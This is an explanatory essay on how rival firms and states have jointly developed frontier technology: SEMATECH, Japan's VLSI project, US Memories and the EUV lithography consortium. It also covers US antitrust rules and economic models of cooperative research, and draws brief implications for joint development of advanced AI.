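# When rival technology developers pool their efforts: historical joint ventures and what they imply for advanced AI

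## What rivals gain and risk by developing a technology together

Competing companies and states sometimes develop a technology together. American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, a joint research organisation, in 1987. Aircraft makers from several European countries jointly built Airbus airliners, and European states together run CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Such projects are difficult to run mostly because the partners remain rivals in other respects. People now discuss joint development of advanced artificial intelligence, where a few frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) do similar and very expensive work in parallel.

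A shared frontier effort is work at the limit of what is technically possible, which organisations jointly fund, staff or own while competing elsewhere. The term excludes joint work on established technology, such as two carmakers putting their badges on the same delivery van, and frontier work done alone, such as a government laboratory building the first machine of its kind.

### Forms of joint effort

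Most shared frontier efforts are joint ventures, which two or more independent organisations own or control together, with or without a separate company. A research consortium is a joint venture that produces knowledge, tools or standards rather than a product for sale. Its members fund the work and often lend staff. The research is precompetitive, meaning that all members can use the results before they compete with their own products.

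In a joint production company, the partners also build and sell something together. They have to agree on the work share, or which part of the design or production each partner does, which also determines who learns what. States that want a common laboratory or reactor usually set up a treaty organisation. Its members are obliged to contribute under international law, and it typically sells nothing.

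Rivals can also fund an independent supplier to develop a machine they all need and sell it to each of them. If the customers gain no control over the supplier, this is not strictly a joint venture, though it can serve the same purpose. The loosest arrangement is a standards body, whose members agree on specifications and do their own development.

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), issued by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Department of Justice (DOJ), distinguished collaborations from mergers. A merger usually ends all competition between the parties in the markets concerned permanently, while a collaboration typically has a limited term and preserves some competition. However, the agencies would ordinarily treat a venture between competitors as a merger if it integrated their operations, ended all competition between them in a market and was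 not set to end within roughly ten years.

Members of a cartel coordinate prices, output or customers without combining any assets, whereas partners in a real joint venture pool capital, technology or other assets to do something they could not do separately. The agencies warned that calling an arrangement a "joint venture" would not protect it if it was a device for raising prices.

### Gains

The most obvious gain is that partners can share fixed costs. An accelerator or a test factory costs about the same whether one organisation uses the results or five do, so five partners who split a $1 billion bill equally each pay $200 million for full access. Partners may also bring different skills, such as one firm's technical expertise and another's manufacturing process. IPdigIT's *R&D cooperation or competition* (2013), an economics blog post, lists both of these gains, along with pooling risk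 and avoiding duplicated work.

Duplication is the hardest item on that list to judge. Running the same experiment in two laboratories wastes effort, but having them try different routes to the same goal protects against one route failing. A consortium that settles early on a single route loses that protection. The same post cites Bernard Ferrari and Jessica Goethals of the consultancy McKinsey, who recommended rivalry as the better way to encourage innovation.

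Research often produces spillovers, benefits that reach other organisations without payment, as when engineers change employers or competitors take products apart. A firm that expects its rivals to copy half of what it finds has reason to spend less on research. Joint development weakens that reason if the likely copiers pay part of the cost in advance. Common standards also save money, mostly through suppliers. A toolmaker who faces one specification instead of five can develop one machine and spread its cost over every buyer.

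### Risks

Each partner may learn more from the others than they agreed to share. Partners usually protect themselves by holding back their best knowledge, and if they all do so, the joint effort has only second-rate knowledge to work with.

Members of a joint venture have an incentive to free ride. Suppose ten members share results equally and one of them lends an engineer whose work is worth $1 million to the group. That member receives $100,000 of the benefit but loses everything the engineer would have contributed at home. Members are therefore tempted to send the people their own laboratories will miss least. A contract can specify exactly how much cash each member contributes, but it can do little to ensure that members send talented people.

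The last risk falls on outsiders, because managers who meet every month to plan research can also talk about prices. The FTC and DOJ worried most about exchanges of current or future prices, output, costs and strategic plans, and of figures that identify a single company. As safeguards, they suggested keeping marketing staff out of research ventures or passing sensitive data through an independent third party. They thought collusion to hold back research itself was less likely, because firms often do research in secret and partners struggle to check on one another. But the same secrecy also hides free riding from the other partners.

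There is statistical evidence to support the worry about collusion. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* uses data on American research joint ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and a policy change that affected the benefits of collusion but not those of shared research. If firms joined only for the research, the change should not have affected whether they joined. In an earlier version of the study, the probability of joining fell by 30% on average. This is consistent with some ventures having served collusion, but it does not identify which ones, and the rest may have done honest research.

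### When joint research means more research

In the standard economic model, whether cooperation raises or lowers the amount of research depends on how much knowledge leaks between firms. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) models an industry with two identical firms. In a slightly simplified form, the price is P = a − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output. Firm i has a unit cost of c − x_i − βx_j, where x_i is its own research and x_j is its rival's. The spillover, β, ranges from 0 (firm i gains nothing from its rival's research) to 1 (it gains as much as the rival does). Research costs γx²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

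The firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Solving the second step first gives each firm's output:

q_i = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3

The last term decides the matter. When β is below 0.5, the factor 2β − 1 is negative: the rival's research makes it a stronger competitor, and this costs firm i more than the leaked knowledge brings in. Above 0.5 the factor is positive and the rival's research helps. A firm that chooses its research alone ignores what it does to the other firm. Two firms that set their research together, so as to maximise their joint profit, take that effect into account. They do less research where it would hurt the partner and more where it would help. Research per firm comes to:

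Chosen separately: x = (a − c)(2 − β) / (4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Chosen jointly: x = (a − c)(1 + β) / (4.5γ − (1 + β)²)

In both cases the firms still compete when they sell. With a = 20, c = 10 and γ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Spillover β | Research per firm, separate | Research per firm, joint | Price, separate | Price, joint | Profit per firm, separate | Profit per firm, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
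| 0 | 2.86 | 1.25 | 11.43 | 12.50 | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 11.11 | 11.11 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 11.23 | 9.58 | 16.2 | 17.4 |

With no spillover (β = 0), cooperation cuts research by more than half and raises the price buyers pay. At β = 0.8, it increases research by almost four fifths and lowers the price. Cooperation raises the firms' profits in both cases, and in this example it raises them most at β = 0, where buyers lose. Rivals' eagerness to work together is therefore poor evidence that anyone else will benefit.

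D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also let the firms coordinate their output, which amounts to a monopoly. At β = 0.8, research then rises further, to 3.78 per firm, because the partners keep more of the returns. But the price rises to 11.60, the highest of the three arrangements. When spillovers are large, buyers do best if rivals cooperate on research but compete on sales, which is the economic case for limiting cooperation to the precompetitive stage. The original article reversed an inequality for small spillovers, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum. The corrected result is that for β up to 0.4, firms that don't cooperate at all come closest to the socially best level of research.

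The erratum also notes that β is partly a choice. General research leaks more than specific development work, and members of a cooperative agreement learn more from each other than outsiders do. Fully integrated laboratories would bring β to 1. Whether cooperation increases research therefore depends largely on how much knowledge the partners share. With β = 0.2, the same two firms each do 2.63 units of research when they work separately. If they set their research levels jointly but share no more knowledge than before, the figure drops to 1.59. If they also open their laboratories to each other completely, it rises to 4.00.

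Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, used a different model and reached compatible conclusions. Industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when competition in the product market is weak, research would leak anyway, extensive sharing is technically feasible, and the work is basic research rather than development. The first condition is hard to meet in AI or any other field where the partners sell close substitutes.

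D'Aspremont and Jacquemin conceded that their model ignored "many crucial aspects" of research. One is secrecy, since firms in the model cannot promise to share and then hold back. The firms also have no private projects alongside the joint one, although real firms usually run both. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* includes both kinds of work and puts the joint share between 20% and 80% of the total, rising with spillovers. Joint and private research reinforce each other in that model, so a partner that keeps a private laboratory is not necessarily acting in bad faith.

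The model also assumes that the two firms are identical, which real partners seldom are. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, extended it to firms of different size. A gap in knowledge is probably the harder problem, because a leader who joins a follower shares more knowledge than it receives, and a single β for both directions cannot represent that difference.

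The model also leaves out the possibility that a technology is dangerous. It assumes that every unit of research lowers costs, so more research is better until the expense outweighs the saving. Katz and Ordover (1990) stated the general rule that private firms have too little incentive to do research that benefits others and too much incentive to do research that harms them. If a technology could cause serious harm, the fall in research at low spillovers, which is a loss in the model, might be welcome. Safety research, however, benefits people who never paid for it, so firms acting alone will tend to do too little of it, and the ordinary argument for pooling applies.

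### What American law allows

Rivals who cooperate are subject to antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition (Europeans call it competition law). The basic American rule is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

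Almost any business agreement restrains somebody's trade, so courts sort agreements into two groups. Agreements to fix prices or output, rig bids, or divide up customers or territories are illegal in themselves, or "per se," and courts do not consider justifications for them. Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, comparing competition under the agreement with what competition would be without it.

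The FTC and DOJ described how they would make that comparison. They look first at the purpose and nature of the agreement, then, if it raises concern, at the partners' market shares. They check whether the partners can still compete independently and whether newcomers could enter. They consider benefits only if harm seems likely, and the agreement must then be reasonably necessary to achieve them. Even a restriction that would otherwise be automatically illegal gets this fuller review if it is reasonably necessary to a real pooling of assets. Most joint research passes, but the agencies are warier where few firms have the specialised assets to do the research, and where a venture would let its members slow the pace of research.

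The FTC and DOJ withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were no longer reliable for modern markets, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement, and the American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) urged them to keep the main themes of the old text. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The distinction between the two groups of agreements comes from the Supreme Court and did not depend on the guidelines.

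Congress had meanwhile responded to the fear of lawsuits with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, now the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which made three changes for joint research. First, courts may not treat a qualifying venture as illegal in itself and must apply the rule of reason. Second, partners who notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement face lower damages. A successful private plaintiff in an antitrust case ordinarily collects three times the damage suffered, but only the actual damage, plus interest and costs, for conduct covered by the notification. For an injury of $50 million, this reduces the award from $150 million to $50 million before interest and costs. Third, a plaintiff who brings a frivolous or bad-faith claim may have to pay the defendants' legal fees. The chipmakers behind SEMATECH were among those who used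 the Act.

The protection has limits that matter for any frontier project. It does not cover dividing markets or exchanging price or cost information that the venture does not need. It also does not cover banning members' outside research, unless the ban is reasonably required to stop partners from misusing one another's proprietary information or the venture's results. Conduct outside the protection may still be legal, but it is subject to the ordinary rules, with triple damages for violations.

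The 1993 amendments extended the law to joint production. The limit on damages covers a production venture only if its main facilities are in the United States and the parties that control it are American or come from countries that treat American firms as well as their own in such ventures. In 2004 Congress extended the law to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them.

None of this is an antitrust exemption, a statutory rule that shields specified cooperation between competitors from liability. A notified venture can still lose in court. Congress said it meant to clarify antitrust law, which businesses may have "mistakenly perceived" as an obstacle to useful cooperation. How much that clarification helps AI companies that want to coordinate on safety is disputed. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption,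 but many wanted official guidance.

### Questions for each case

A jet engine company and a genome project have little in common on the surface. Five questions make them comparable.

- Who paid? Governments, members and customers want different things for their money, and a partner who pays in finished components has more room to favour its own industry than one who pays cash.
- What did the partners share? In the model, this separates a venture that increases research from one that merely sets a smaller joint budget.
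- What did they withhold? A member may keep a key component, a manufacturing recipe or its best people at home. Sometimes this ruins a project, and sometimes it is the only reason a member was willing to join.
- What held the members together when their interests diverged? It may have been a treaty, money already spent, a common outside threat, or simply that no member could afford to go on alone.
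- What did the effort achieve, and would the members have achieved it anyway? The second half of that question rarely has a firm answer, because nobody can rerun an industry without its consortium.

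## SEMATECH: American chipmakers share manufacturing research

American chipmakers founded the consortium SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") in 1987, when Japanese competitors were making better memory chips and selling more of them. *Competition and Cooperation* (2002), a comparative history, treats Japan's VLSI project, a consortium of the late 1970s, as SEMATECH's model.

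### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 the Japanese computer industry heard rumours that IBM was planning a new computer built with very large scale integration (VLSI), which packed far more circuits onto one chip than earlier methods allowed. Leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party thought Japan's computer makers were too numerous and too divided to cope, and they proposed a joint laboratory. The companies opposed it. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), which drew on interviews and internal records, reports that they wanted subsidies they could use as they chose. The trade ministry, MITI, also had doubts, because it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs in 1971 and even the paired firms had hardly cooperated. The companies eventually accepted the laboratory because the subsidies depended on it.

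Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba ran Japan's VLSI chip project from 1976 to 1980 and divided the work by how close it was to market. The joint laboratory worked on "common and basic" technology, such as drawing very fine circuit patterns and growing purer silicon crystals. Applied work went to two group laboratories, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and the other for NEC and Toshiba. The group laboratories were spread across the companies' own sites and exchanged little information. Yasuo Tarui, the government engineer who directed the joint laboratory, considered dividing the work this way one reason for its success. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, he limited the laboratory's research to fundamental problems that all five firms shared and left out design techniques close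 to products.

About 100 researchers worked in the joint laboratory, most of them on loan from the five firms. It occupied a wing of NEC's research centre, a location the firms had argued over for half a year. Tarui listed the engineers he wanted and asked the companies to lend them, so the companies could not just send the people they would miss least.

The project cost about 70 billion yen ($288 million), of which the state provided 30 billion (43%). METI, MITI's successor, puts the figures at 73 and 29 billion. The state provided its share as interest-free loans that the firms had to repay, so the real subsidy was smaller than the amount it lent. Even so, by Sakakibara's account, the project's average yearly spending was two to three times what the five firms could otherwise have spent on chip research.

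The researchers built three types of machine for drawing circuits with electron beams, and the project produced more than a thousand patent applications. Only 16% of these came from inventors at different companies working together. Tarui thought this showed significant interaction, though most of the inventions were still made within a single company. Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. The VLSI project was responsible for only part of that rise, because the state telephone company was running its own chip projects at the same time.

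### Fourteen members and the Pentagon

By the mid-1980s, American chipmakers were good at designing devices but clearly behind the Japanese in manufacturing them. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* that American plants got 80 to 90% of their wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) through the production line, while Japanese plants managed 98%. He also recalled that a Japanese plant turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same equipment.

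The military also had reason to worry, because its weapons depended on chips that might soon come only from abroad. A Defense Science Board report in 1987 described the decline as a possible threat to national security. The Department of Defense then agreed to pay up to $100 million a year, just under half of a budget of roughly $200 million. Federal funding eventually totaled about $850 million. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion in which Moore spoke, thought the companies would probably not have formed SEMATECH without the government. In his view, its involvement made most of them feel they could not risk being left out.

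The fourteen members included specialist chipmakers such as Intel, Advanced Micro Devices and Micron, and computer companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard that made chips for their own machines. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with chip sales of $50 million therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. Cypress's head, T. J. Rodgers, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club," MIT Technology Review reported.

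SEMATECH's by-laws barred it from selling chips, and its members remained free to do any research they liked on their own. Foreign-owned companies could not join, and in 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese applicant. Irwin and Klenow identify the applicant as Hitachi's American subsidiary, but Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* identifies it as NEC.

The government did little to direct the research. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a review by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the money came as grants with no fixed technical targets, and that the Pentagon's research agency had a seat on the board but no vote. This independence mattered because the members soon abandoned their original plan.

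### Why the first plan failed

SEMATECH's members planned to develop chipmaking processes together. The consortium would run two production lines, one based on IBM's technology for DRAM (the memory chips most computers use) and the other on AT&T's technology for a faster type of memory. Engineers would perfect the manufacturing process at a plant in Austin, Texas, and members would take the results back to their own companies. *SEMATECH 1990*, a report to Congress (Mayer, 1990), described the intended transfers as "large, integrated, connectable chunks" of technology.

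The members turned out to want different things from the consortium. The largest already had advanced processes and joined mainly to keep American toolmakers in business, while smaller members hoped to receive leading-edge processes. If the members had shared processes as planned, the largest would have taught the smaller ones and learned little in return.

The members also competed on their manufacturing processes. Making a chip takes more than a hundred steps, and companies often know from experiment that a step works without knowing exactly why. A firm that gets more good chips out of each wafer has lower costs than its rivals, so its settings and tricks are valuable. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, considered members' reluctance to share this knowledge to be the main reason the plan changed.

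The Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011) recounts a story about SEMATECH's early days from William Spencer, who ran the consortium from 1990 to 1997. An engineer on loan to Austin told him her company had instructed her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." This was sensible advice for any one company, but if all fourteen members gave it, none of their engineers would share anything.

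Moore recalled that SEMATECH could do little to improve manufacturing without running a production line at full volume. Many faults appear only when a plant processes thousands of wafers. Because SEMATECH could not sell chips, it would have had to bear the whole cost of such a line, and it had already spent heavily on production equipment with little result.

Meanwhile, American toolmakers, many of them small firms with a single product, were failing. Chipmakers told the government that several Japanese suppliers had delayed deliveries of advanced equipment to American customers by two years or more. The chipmakers were also reluctant to show new chip designs to suppliers that might have ties to their Japanese rivals. All SEMATECH members would benefit if the American toolmakers survived, but no member could rescue them alone.

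In 1989 SEMATECH therefore made tools its main business. External research projects, most of them with suppliers, took 20% of its budget in 1988, 30% in 1989 and a planned 53% in 1990, according to Mayer. The plant in Austin became mainly a place to test equipment.

Tools were easier to share because every member bought them anyway. If SEMATECH helped a supplier build a more reliable etching machine, Intel and Texas Instruments could both buy it and keep secret their own recipes for using it. Members got the knowledge by buying the machine, so they didn't have to persuade a competitor's engineers to share it. Japan's joint laboratory had similarly concentrated on materials and pattern-drawing machines, with help from about fifty outside companies.

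The change moved the secrecy problem to the suppliers, who feared that their designs would leak to competing toolmakers. Disputes over intellectual property delayed contracts, and SEMATECH had only three in place by June 1989. The consortium eventually let suppliers keep most of the rights and moved most projects to the suppliers' sites.

SEMATECH at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Non-members objected strongly, as did suppliers, because the rule cut them off from customers, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members kept an option to get new equipment six to nine months early, but from then on much of the benefit went to companies that had paid no dues.

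SEMATECH tried and failed to rescue GCA, an American maker of steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto a wafer one small area at a time. SEMATECH planned to buy 15 to 20 steppers for $24 million to $32 million and lend them to at least five members, whose engineers would help improve them. It eventually put $75 million into GCA. The members could pay for a better machine, but this did not make GCA a lasting business, and the company closed. Chipmakers later took a different approach, jointly funding lithography through a single supplier.

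### People, benchmarks and a timetable

Members lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. Many companies did not send their best people at first, so Spencer picked the engineers he wanted and pressed their chief executives to release them, much as Tarui had done in Japan. He also urged companies to promote or reward people when they came back, because otherwise the best of them tended to leave for competitors. That recognition also gave returning engineers the standing to get their companies to adopt SEMATECH's results.

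Members could share some information without revealing secrets. In what SEMATECH called blind benchmarking, they anonymously submitted about 50 performance figures, and each could recognise only its own in the results. A company could see how far its factories lagged behind the leaders, but not what the leaders did differently. CSIS recounts that one company discovered it paid more for electricity than any other member and used the figures to negotiate a lower rate.

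The most influential shared product was probably a timetable, the national technology roadmap that the industry's trade association began in 1992 with SEMATECH in a central role. The roadmap set out what chips would require of equipment and materials over the next 15 years, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH*. A lens maker could then plan for a finer generation of circuits without persuading each chipmaker to disclose its plans. SEMATECH also set a goal of shortening the interval between generations from three years to two, which the industry had achieved by the mid-1990s.

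The companies agreed to speed up, and each still had reason to beat the schedule, though rivals who agree on a pace could also agree on a slow one. Moore also thought that simply being allowed to talk to each other had made the companies' own research more efficient. Before the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, fear of antitrust suits had kept them from discussing their research outside a few conferences. When they began to do so, they found they were working on essentially the same problems.

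### Departures, independence and foreign members

SEMATECH lost some of its members because it shifted its focus to suppliers. From December 1989, members could give two years' notice to leave. Mayer warned at the time that the reorganisation was straining the alliance because it favoured the large members' aims over the small members'. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had given up developing advanced processes in favour of grants to equipment companies.

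In 1994 SEMATECH, which had eleven remaining members, announced that it would give up its federal subsidy, and the payments ended in fiscal 1996. The members then paid more than they had before, which is the best evidence that they found the consortium useful. However, it does not show how useful SEMATECH was to companies that had left or never joined, or whether taxpayers got good value.

Keeping foreign companies out was also becoming harder to justify. By 1989 Texas Instruments was selling Hitachi's memory chips and Motorola was exchanging technology with Toshiba. Then the industry had to move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, which yield more chips per wafer but need new tools throughout the factory. Ham and colleagues put the cost of developing these tools at more than $10 billion, compared with about $1 billion for the previous size. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier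 change of wafer size, and their representatives said that paying to develop everyone's tools had cost more than early access was worth.

In 1995 SEMATECH set up an international project with thirteen chipmakers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan. It cost $26 million for the first 18 months, or $2 million per member. The project left suppliers to pay for development, but it tested tools and agreed on standards. For example, suppliers had faced ten different systems for carrying 200-millimetre wafers around a factory, but for 300-millimetre wafers the project and a parallel Japanese consortium agreed to accept only two. Some suppliers invested in 300-millimetre equipment before chipmakers were ready to buy it and complained that SEMATECH had pushed them too early. When most of an industry's customers set a schedule together, they can also shift its risks onto their suppliers.

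The whole organisation became International SEMATECH in 1999, with eight American and five foreign members. Almost no new American chipmaker had joined since the founding, which Moore counted among SEMATECH's disappointments. SEMATECH later expanded into manufacturing research for solar panels, and the Albany NanoCollege, a research centre in New York State, eventually absorbed it.

### Did members do less research?

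Irwin and Klenow studied whether SEMATECH led its members to spend more or less on research. They considered two hypotheses about the consortium's purpose. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members promised each other to fund research that would otherwise leak to competitors, so total spending should rise by at most their dues of 1% of sales. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stopped duplicating one another's work, so spending should fall. If fourteen companies each planned the same $10 million test and instead ran it once together, they would save $130 million and learn just as much.

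The study used accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies listed as semiconductor firms, including only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members. It compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, after allowing for each firm's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes each year. Membership lowered research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of research spending by all the firms in the sample.

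Irwin and Klenow took this as support for sharing. They concluded that if SEMATECH simply saved its members money, the members had good reason to pay for it themselves, and sharing did not justify a government subsidy.

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious problems. Twelve of the 71 companies did not make or design semiconductors. The published table had switched the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate printed as −1.04 percentage points should have been about −0.01. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of the other figures, even with the same data and software. They also objected to the statistical method, which gives biased results when it includes the previous year's spending and covers only a few years per firm.

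They then added 46 companies and five more years of data. The table gives the estimated effect of membership on research spending, in percentage points of sales, with standard errors in brackets. The weighted estimates give more influence to firms with more assets.

| Estimate | Unweighted | Weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow, as published, 1970–1993 | −1.30 (0.49) | −1.02 (0.33) |
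| Flamm and Wang, rerun of the same data | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Flamm and Wang, makers of a broad range of chips, to 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |
| Flamm and Wang, all makers and designers of integrated circuits, to 1998 | −6.53 (8.47) | −3.70 (1.37) |

The weighted estimates all indicate a reduction, but the unweighted ones vary widely. When Flamm and Wang used a method meant to avoid the bias, the results became too imprecise to rule out no effect. They concluded, with strong reservations, that membership probably reduced research spending somewhat. Irwin and Klenow had reached a similar conclusion, but with much more confidence in the size of the effect.

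Bookkeeping could account for some of the drop in members' reported research spending. Flamm asked how members had recorded their dues. If a company did not count its dues as research, its reported spending could fall by up to 1% of sales without any change in its laboratories. The smallest published estimate of the drop is about that size.

Flamm and Wang's objection to the inference would stand even if every figure in the data were right, because a fall in spending cannot show why members cooperated. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, rivals who set their budgets together spend less when little knowledge leaks between them, whether or not they were duplicating work. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary work before a $20 million project of their own that will bring in $45 million. Alone, each would lose $5 million, so neither starts.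 If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and brings in $45 million, and their combined research spending rises from nothing to $70 million.

Flamm and Wang also disputed the conclusion about subsidies. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown in 1962 that an inventor who cannot charge each user what an invention is worth to that user may do too little research, even if none of the research leaks. A subsidy might therefore be justified under either hypothesis.

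### What caused the American recovery

American chipmakers regained the lead in the early 1990s, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH part of the credit. Neither study tests this, because both compare members with non-members and so can't detect a benefit that reached the whole American industry. Such shared gains could have been a large part of the benefit after 1991, when non-members could also buy the improved tools. Irwin and Klenow looked at productivity, but the figures were too volatile to support a conclusion.

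The American industry's recovery had plenty of other causes. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement restrained Japanese competition, and Japan later went into recession. American companies also moved from memory chips to microprocessors, where they were strong. David Mowery, an economist who discussed the evidence with Moore and Flamm, thought it almost impossible to say what would have happened without SEMATECH. SEMATECH may well have helped, particularly with tools, but nobody has measured how much.

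### US Memories: a joint factory that nobody would pay for

In June 1989, while SEMATECH was turning to suppliers, seven of its members announced a more ambitious venture called US Memories, a joint production company that would make DRAMs in the United States using technology licensed from IBM. The seven were IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard, Intel, LSI Logic, Advanced Micro Devices and National Semiconductor. Most American companies had stopped making DRAMs in the mid-1980s, and in 1988 the chips had been scarce and expensive.

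The partners were to invest $500 million and borrow another $500 million, according to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry*. Companies that used memory chips would own 70% and chipmakers 30%, Tech Monitor reported. Each partner would receive chips in proportion to its investment and would promise to buy a minimum number.

The shortage was ending by the time of the announcement. The price of a one-megabit DRAM fell from $40 in June 1988 to $14 a year later. Apple and Sun Microsystems refused to join. Sanford Kane, the former IBM executive in charge, cut the plan to a single factory, with $150 million from partners and $200 million from Wall Street. In return for the smaller investment, he needed guaranteed buyers for at least 75% of the output.

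The Los Angeles Times' *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990) describes the meeting that ended the venture, held in a Dallas hotel in January 1990. The chairman showed representatives of eleven companies a poster with two empty columns, one for how much each company would invest and one for how many chips it would buy. The investments totaled less than $150 million. IBM and Digital were the only computer makers that would commit to buying a significant part of their supply from the venture. Kane announced the end of the venture a few days later.

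In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990), he blamed American companies for thinking "tactically, not strategically." The chairman, Wilfred Corrigan of LSI Logic, accused Japanese producers of cutting prices to keep their customers from joining, but nobody produced firm evidence. Rodgers of Cypress, who had also criticised SEMATECH, called the venture "a lousy investment, a sucker's deal."

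The size of the investment explains part of the difference from SEMATECH. The original $500 million averaged $71 million for each of the seven backers, with no matching government money, while SEMATECH capped dues at $15 million a year. But the eleven companies in Dallas could have afforded the reduced plan, which needed only about $14 million from each, roughly a year's dues for a large SEMATECH member.

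The promise to buy was probably the harder part. A SEMATECH member could ignore a disappointing result and lose only its dues. A partner in US Memories would have had to keep buying its chips even if a competitor's were better or cheaper, and overpaying for memory would have put a computer maker at a disadvantage in its own market. Falling prices made that risk obvious and removed the reason for joining, since companies that had feared a shortage could now buy as many chips as they wanted.

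The same companies were still willing to work with rivals on other terms. Within ten days of US Memories' collapse, Intel agreed to sell memory chips made by the Japanese firm NMB Semiconductor, and IBM agreed to develop a 64-megabit chip with Siemens of Germany and split the cost equally. Both said they would have made these deals even if the venture had survived.

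## Extreme ultraviolet lithography: rival chipmakers fund one supplier

American chipmakers would not share a memory factory in 1990, but several of them later jointly funded a machine that no single company was prepared to develop alone. The machine prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and factories need it to make the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells it. SEMATECH had turned towards suppliers after its members found it easier to share tools than manufacturing processes. Chipmakers applied the same principle to EUV, a far more expensive and uncertain technology.

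### Why no company would pay alone

In lithography, a machine projects a circuit pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The factory repeats this dozens of times to build up a chip. Finer patterns generally need light of a shorter wavelength. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, recounts that by the 1980s engineers already understood the limits of deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which chipmakers went on to use for decades.

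EUV light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Air and glass both absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost flawless mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers vaporise 50,000 tiny drops of tin every second to produce the light.

Many experts doubted that EUV would be useful. When AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed EUV research to the US government in 1986, the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need such fine patterns. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to replace DUV, behind one X-ray method and two that used particle beams. As late as 2005, a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV.

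A toolmaker working alone would have borne that risk with only a handful of possible customers. It would also have depended on other companies to develop the masks, chemicals and measuring instruments its machines needed to be useful. Intel had more money, and its chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992. But Intel did not make lithography machines, and a toolmaker could hardly recover its costs by selling to Intel alone.

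Intel's research director, John Carruthers, concluded that the company had to bet a billion dollars on an industry-wide project. According to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile of the Japanese pioneer of EUV, Grove pounded the table in anger at the proposal. Gordon Moore saw no alternative, and at an industry meeting he invited other companies to join.

### EUV LLC and the national laboratories

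Most of the American researchers working on EUV were at the Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia national laboratories. When the Department of Energy stopped funding the work in the mid-1990s, Intel paid to keep the researchers together. In 1997 Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices formed EUV LLC, a company that promised the laboratories $250 million over three years.

The consortium paid for all the research, and other American companies could join for at least $5 million, or 2% of the budget, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). IBM and Micron eventually joined, although Micron had left SEMATECH over its grants to equipment companies.

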